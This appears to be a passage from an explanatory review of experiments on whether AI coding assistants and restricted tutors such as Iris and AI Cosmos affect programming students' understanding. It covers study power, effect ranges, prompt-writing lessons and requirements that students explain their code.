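Researchers usually want at least an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect they are looking for. When they compare two separate groups of equal size, a rough rule gives the number of people they need:

people per group ≈ 16 / d²

Detecting a medium effect (Cohen's d of 0.5) requires about 64 people per group, or 128 in total. Detecting a small effect (0.2) requires about 400 per group. Testing the same people with and without AI requires fewer people, about 34 for a medium effect if their two scores are moderately correlated.

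Alakmeh and colleagues had about a one in five chance of detecting a medium effect. Kazemitabaar and colleagues had about an even chance, and Qiao and colleagues had a lower one. The two German experiments together had about a 90 percent chance. The next table shows which effects each result can rule out, based on rough calculations from the published averages and spreads. A negative number means people scored lower with AI or after using it.

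| Study | Difference in percentage points | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Alakmeh and colleagues | −3 | −25 to +20 |
| Qiao and colleagues | −4 | −19 to +11 |
| Kazemitabaar and colleagues, writing programs one day after the course | −2 | −17 to +13 |
| Kazemitabaar and colleagues, writing programs a week later | +9 | −7 to +26 |
| Lehmann and colleagues, both laboratory experiments | +3 | −2 to +9 |

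The results in the first three rows are compatible with a loss as large as the 15 points in the Trio trial. Small samples are therefore enough to explain why the experiments on web applications found no clear loss. Small samples can't explain the German results, which rule out an average loss of more than about two points, or half a question out of 20.

But the German test may have been easier to pass without deep understanding. It covered basics such as printing text and `if` statements, and its questions resembled the course exercises. A student who copied a solution and remembered its syntax could probably answer some of them. The same weakness is less likely to explain the results from the Codex course, where learners had to write and change whole programs and were graded on how well the programs worked.

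In both the German experiments and the Codex course, students who knew more at the start seemed to benefit more from AI. On program-writing tasks a week later in the Codex course, learners with high Scratch scores averaged 86 percent if they had used Codex and 63 percent if they hadn't. Those with low Scratch scores averaged 34 and 36 percent. These subgroups had only 16 to 18 learners each. In the German experiments, ChatGPT helped students who scored in the top half on the first test but made almost no difference to the final scores of the rest. An average over both halves would therefore overstate the benefit to complete beginners, even if AI harmed nobody.

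### "No improvement" and "no harm"

Qiao and colleagues concluded that Copilot did not improve comprehension, but this does not show that Copilot does no harm. The two claims depend on opposite ends of the range in the table. Researchers must rule out a large gain to show that a tool brings no worthwhile improvement, but to show that it does no serious harm, they must decide how large a loss they would accept and then rule out anything worse. Medical researchers call a study designed for this second purpose a non-inferiority trial.

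None of the four research groups tested for harm in this way. If the largest acceptable loss were five points, only the German laboratory study would pass. That study doesn't rule out an improvement from ChatGPT, because a gain of nine points also fits its data. The range for the Copilot experiment includes both a serious loss and a useful gain, so the experiment can't rule out either.

Even if comprehension stays the same, people can end up with more code that they don't understand. Copilot users passed 71 percent more tests but knew no more about the app. Without AI, someone who gets more of a feature working has usually learned more about the surrounding code. Contractor and Reyes describe a similar programming trial, in which ChatGPT users did better than a control group on an exercise, but both groups improved by almost the same amount on a supervised test without AI.

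## Can teaching or tool design protect understanding?

Universities have tried restricting chatbots so that students can't get code to paste in, teaching students what to ask chatbots, and making students explain their work so that they have less reason to paste in code. These measures often change how students use AI, but there is little evidence so far that they improve students' understanding of code.

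### A tutor that won't write the code

CodeAid, a classroom tool that Kazemitabaar and colleagues described in 2024, was an early attempt to protect understanding through tool design. It answered with explanations and pseudocode (an outline of a program's steps that a computer can't run), so students still had to write the code. The researchers studied how students used the tool and what they thought of it, not whether it improved their learning.

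Iris is a similar tutor from the Technical University of Munich (TUM). In *Iris*, Bassner, Frankford and Krusche (2024) describe a version that ran on GPT-3.5 and could read the exercise, the student's code and the results of automatic tests, so students didn't have to paste anything in. The developers instructed the model to offer one subtle clue or a question, and never to reply with code, pseudocode or concrete steps. GPT-3.5 tended to give away solutions anyway, so they added a step in which the model checked its draft against these rules and revised it if it broke them.

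A student whose averaging function crashes on an empty list might be asked, "What is the length of a list with nothing in it?" The student would still have to work out the fix.

TUM's *Study Results* gives the figures from a 2026 trial in which Bassner, Lenk-Ostendorf and colleagues compared Iris with unrestricted ChatGPT and with no AI. Students in a CS1 course had 90 minutes to write a program that adds up numbers using threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time. Threads are difficult for beginners because they can interfere with each other. If two threads both read a running total of 10, and one adds 3 while the other adds 4, the program may store 13 or 14 instead of 17.

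TUM's *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (2026) compared students who used ChatGPT, Iris or only ordinary web resources without AI. ChatGPT users averaged 72 percent on the exercise, Iris users 57.5 percent and students without AI 30 percent. All three groups improved on a knowledge test, but their results did not differ significantly on that test or on a test of code comprehension.

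The trial can't show that Iris protects understanding, because ChatGPT users had no measurable loss of understanding. With about 90 students per group, the trial had roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.42 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. The researchers also excluded 177 of the original 452 participants for data quality reasons, which may have made the groups less alike.

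Students found ChatGPT easier to use than Iris and more helpful for solving problems with the exercise. TUM calls this a "comfort trap" because ChatGPT users liked their tool more but learned no more. They apparently learned no less either, so the trial doesn't show that the comfort harmed their learning.

Iris may motivate students slightly more than ChatGPT does. Iris users reported more interest in the task for its own sake than students without AI did (d = 0.55), while ChatGPT users' advantage over students without AI was not statistically significant. However, the difference between Iris and ChatGPT could easily be due to chance (p = 0.234), so this is weak evidence for choosing the restricted tool.

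In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, students who used a restricted chatbot understood their own code much better than students who used a coding agent, but that comparison did not include an ordinary chatbot. Clearer evidence that withholding answers helps comes from mathematics. Bastani and co-workers found that unrestricted GPT-4 harmed school students' results on a later exam without AI, and that a version designed to give hints largely avoided this harm. Contractor and Reyes estimated the benefit of the hints at 0.18 standard deviations.

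Contractor and Reyes identified six experiments, including those of Bastani and Bassner, in which researchers steered some learners towards a different way of using the same AI tool. Later test scores rose by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations in four of the experiments, but not in the other two, one of which was the Munich trial. Steering can therefore work in some settings, but the Munich result is a reason not to assume that it will work for code.

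### When a restriction gets in the way

Restricting AI can also remove useful help. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (2025), Fischer, Rau and Rilke gave 334 university students 25 minutes to study a textbook excerpt on introductory economics. Some had only the text, some could use a GPT-4 tutor throughout, and some had to read for ten minutes before they could use the tutor. All then took a multiple-choice test without the text or the tutor.

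Students with unrestricted access scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those with only the text. Students who had to wait scored 0.13 higher, which could easily be due to chance. The difference between the two AI groups is also uncertain (p = 0.066). The students who had to wait sent more and longer prompts as soon as the tutor became available, and Fischer and colleagues suggest that these bursts interrupted their studying.

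This result is weak evidence about tools such as Iris, because the restriction was a delay, after which students could ask the tutor anything. They also had no program or essay to hand in that they could have delegated to it. The experiment is more relevant to lookup, where it suggests that making people wait for explanations may do more harm than good.

In Giebl's experiment, students learned more if they tried a programming task before searching for help, perhaps because the attempt showed them what they didn't understand. The economics students only had to read, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict.

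A small programming trial suggests that giving students extra features may matter as much as withholding complete solutions. *AI Cosmos* (2026), a paper from Tsinghua University, tested the university's own learning system on 54 students, mostly first-year undergraduates, who were learning algorithms for programming contests. They were probably more advanced than a typical CS1 class. One group used an unrestricted chatbot. Another used the same model, instructed to act as a teacher and withhold complete solutions. A third used AI Cosmos, which also withheld complete solutions but included a workspace for writing, running and debugging code.

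| | Unrestricted chatbot | Chatbot as teacher | AI Cosmos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 17 | 18 | 19 |
| Average score on two new problems a week later | 61.5 | 49.8 | 68.0 |
| Students who mastered both problems | 3 | 2 | 7 |

Users of the teacher chatbot, which withheld code, had the lowest average score, but the differences in average score were not statistically significant. The 12-point gap between the two chatbots has a margin of error of about 20 points either way. AI Cosmos users mastered significantly more problems than users of the teacher chatbot, but had no clear advantage over users of the unrestricted chatbot. Mastery meant a substantially complete and correct version of the intended algorithm.

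The workspace may have helped because students had to build and repair their own programs. A hint about an algorithm doesn't provide that practice by itself. But the researchers recruited 140 students, of whom 100 took the first test and only 54 of those finished the study, so the result needs repeating with a larger group.

### Teaching students what to ask

A student can also ask an ordinary chatbot to behave like a tutor. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging GenAI policy and practice*, tested ways of teaching this in an introductory programming course at the University of Toronto Mississauga. For the averaging function, a suitable prompt might be:

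"Act as a tutor for a student in a first programming course. My function crashes when the list is empty, and I don't see where the zero comes from. Don't give me corrected code. Ask me one question at a time."

This prompt has all six parts the researchers looked for: a role for the chatbot, the learner's level, a description of the problem, what the student finds confusing, an instruction not to give a finished answer, and a request for a particular way of teaching.

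The researchers randomly assigned all 1,024 students in the course to one of four versions of a lesson in the eighth week. The shortest was a two-sentence reminder to use AI as a tutor, not a shortcut. In another version, students read comics in which a fictional student wrote good prompts. In the third, they built prompts by choosing each part from three options. In the longest, they also wrote each part in their own words and got automatic feedback from GPT-4o.

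Students wrote prompts in the first week, again right after the lesson, and a third time about six weeks later. The last test was an optional final exam question that students answered on paper without AI. The analysis covers the 431 students who completed every stage.

| Lesson | Typical time | Prompt score before | Straight after | Six weeks later | Final exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sentence reminder | 1 min | 24% | 32% | 31% | 67% |
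| Reading examples | 3 min | 24% | 64% | 39% | 71% |
| Choosing the parts | 11 min | 24% | 69% | 40% | 69% |
| Choosing and writing the parts | 37 min | 23% | 74% | 47% | 71% |

The three longer lessons clearly improved prompts more than the reminder did, but much of the improvement had disappeared by the exam. Some students may have forgotten what they learned. The tests also differed. Students took the earlier ones at home with chatbots available, and the exam question was about databases, which the course hadn't covered. By the exam, students had also lost much of what they had gained in telling the chatbot what not to provide, the part of the prompt that most directly prevents delegation.

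Xiao and colleagues conclude that even the reminder had a lasting effect. This effect is less certain than the benefit of the longer lessons, because no group went without instruction. The reminder group's scores rose by only a few points between the first week and the eighth, and the students might have improved that much from their programming course alone.

Better prompting did not clearly lead to better programming knowledge, as final exam scores did not differ significantly between the four groups. Students who had the longest lesson scored about four points higher than those who had only the reminder, with a plausible range from about one point lower to eight points higher. The trial therefore rules out a large benefit, but a smaller, useful one remains possible. It can't show whether any of the lessons was better than no instruction, because every group received some.

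One reason may be that the tests measured whether students could write a good prompt when asked, not whether they did so while working on an assignment. Students in all four groups said they used AI for learning more than once a week on average, and no group reported significantly more such use than the group that had read only the reminder. Students who ask for explanations still have to think about the answers and practise writing code.

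Other evidence on instruction is mixed. Contractor and Reyes describe two experiments that gave students written guidance on using AI. In one, test scores rose by 0.22 standard deviations. In the other, students pasted fewer questions into the AI but did no better on the exam. Third Bit (2026) summarises an experiment in which students did better with a structured series of programming lessons using ChatGPT than with unstructured use. But students in the structured lessons also talked more with classmates and instructors, which may have helped them as much as any change in how they used the chatbot.

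### Making students explain their code

Students who expect to explain their program have a reason to understand it, whoever wrote it. Teachers can create that expectation by grading answers to questions about learners' code, which a teacher or an automatic tool generates from the program a student has just submitted. For the averaging function, a student might have to say what `total` contains after the second number in the list 2, 4, 6 (6), or how many times the loop runs for an empty list (zero). A classmate who used Python's built-in `sum` function would have no loop and would get different questions, so copying answers would be of little use.

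Lehtinen's and Balepur's teams used such questions only to measure understanding. Neither tested whether students learn more about their code when they know they will face graded questions about it.

Some indirect evidence suggests that graded questions would help. In Grinschgl and co-workers' experiments on offloading, warning people about the test largely protected their memory. Rewards may matter as well. Participants in the Trio trial earned the same whatever they scored on the quiz, and those with AI learned less. Laboratory experiments by Lehmann, Contractor and Fischer and their respective colleagues rewarded correct answers, and none found an average loss in learning. These experiments differed in many other ways, so the rewards may not explain the results, but the pattern is a good reason to test graded questions.

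Students could paste the questions and their program into a chatbot, so they need to answer at least some of the questions under supervision. In a code interview, a teacher asks a student in person to explain the program, predict what it will do or make a small change. The teacher can follow up on a vague answer, which makes it harder to get by with a memorised explanation. For example, a student who says the averaging function "handles errors" might have to show which line handles an empty list.

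Interviewing each of the 1,024 students in the Toronto course for ten minutes would take about 170 hours for a single assignment. A teacher could interview a random fifth of the class in about 34 hours, and every student would still have a reason to prepare. But some students freeze when questioned in person or struggle to explain code in a second language, so a student who interviews poorly may still understand the code.

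A tool can also require an explanation before learners can use its code. It might write the averaging function but keep the copy button locked until the learner has explained what the function does with an empty list. This would interrupt the habit of going straight from the prompt to the running program, which was common among the agent users in Schutz and colleagues' study. It would also make the tool slower to use, and learners could type anything to unlock the code unless the tool checked their answers well.

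The closest evidence comes from other kinds of requirements. Contractor and Reyes describe an experiment on reading comprehension in secondary schools, in which students who had to take notes while using AI scored 0.13 to 0.14 standard deviations higher on later tests than those who used it without taking notes. Having to make changes by hand may also have protected children's understanding in the Codex course.

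### What instructors built for their own classes

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial, in which instructors built AI tools of many designs for their own courses. It ran for three semesters with 7,200 students in 55 classes. The researchers randomly assigned classes to introduce their tools immediately or a term later, and compared exam results with those from earlier years. Students took the exams without AI.

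Exam scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations more in the classes that introduced their tools immediately, with a margin of error from 0.06 to 0.59. The difference was 0.26 when each class counted equally. Most instructors required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before getting an answer. The gain is encouraging for explanation requirements, but the tools also included practice questions, simulations and help finding course materials. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was too small to show which designs worked.

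The results may not apply to understanding code, because the exams tested course subjects such as statistics, machine learning and optimisation. Some of the students may have written programs, but the trial did not test whether they understood them. The instructors' designs also didn't always work as intended. One professor who wanted a chatbot to hold back said, "I changed the prompt several times, but it kept giving out details".

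### What happens when a deadline is close?

A restricted tutor can't stop a student from opening ChatGPT in another window. In a smaller TUM experiment, 33 students worked on a timed Java task with Iris, ChatGPT or no AI. Based on interviews afterwards, time pressure was the main influence on their choice of tools, and they put finishing quickly ahead of learning. The agent was also popular with Balepur and colleagues' students, which again suggests that many people would choose the faster tool if they could.

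Most students may not use a restricted tutor much. In the three introductory courses where Bassner and colleagues first surveyed Iris users, only 221 of 1,655 students had sent it at least ten messages, including 72 of 1,141 in the largest course. The availability of human tutors may explain some of the low use, and the figures don't show how many students used ChatGPT instead.

But students don't always abandon a restricted tool. Iris users in the smaller experiment liked not having to explain their exercise or paste in their code, so a restricted tutor can compete on convenience. In Li and colleagues' trial, one professor saw students use the course's AI more as deadlines approached. Exam scores rose in the classes with instructors' tools, even though students in that trial could presumably still use public chatbots for their coursework. A course tool may help even when students have alternatives.

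Small obstacles can also discourage delegation. Students in Lehmann and colleagues' experiments asked for fewer solutions when the computers blocked copying and pasting. As *Training to Code with Generative AI* (2024) explains, they would have had to copy out the question by hand. Blocking copy and paste worked in a laboratory, but it would achieve little on a student's own laptop, where a coding agent can read the assignment directly.

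Asking students questions about their code still works if they switch tools. A student who delegates an assignment to a chatbot the night before it is due will have to study the program before a supervised quiz or interview. Two people in the Trio trial did well after questioning the AI about code it had written for them, so students may be able to catch up this way. They would have time to do so if the questions came a few days after the deadline, and more reason to if the answers earned marks.
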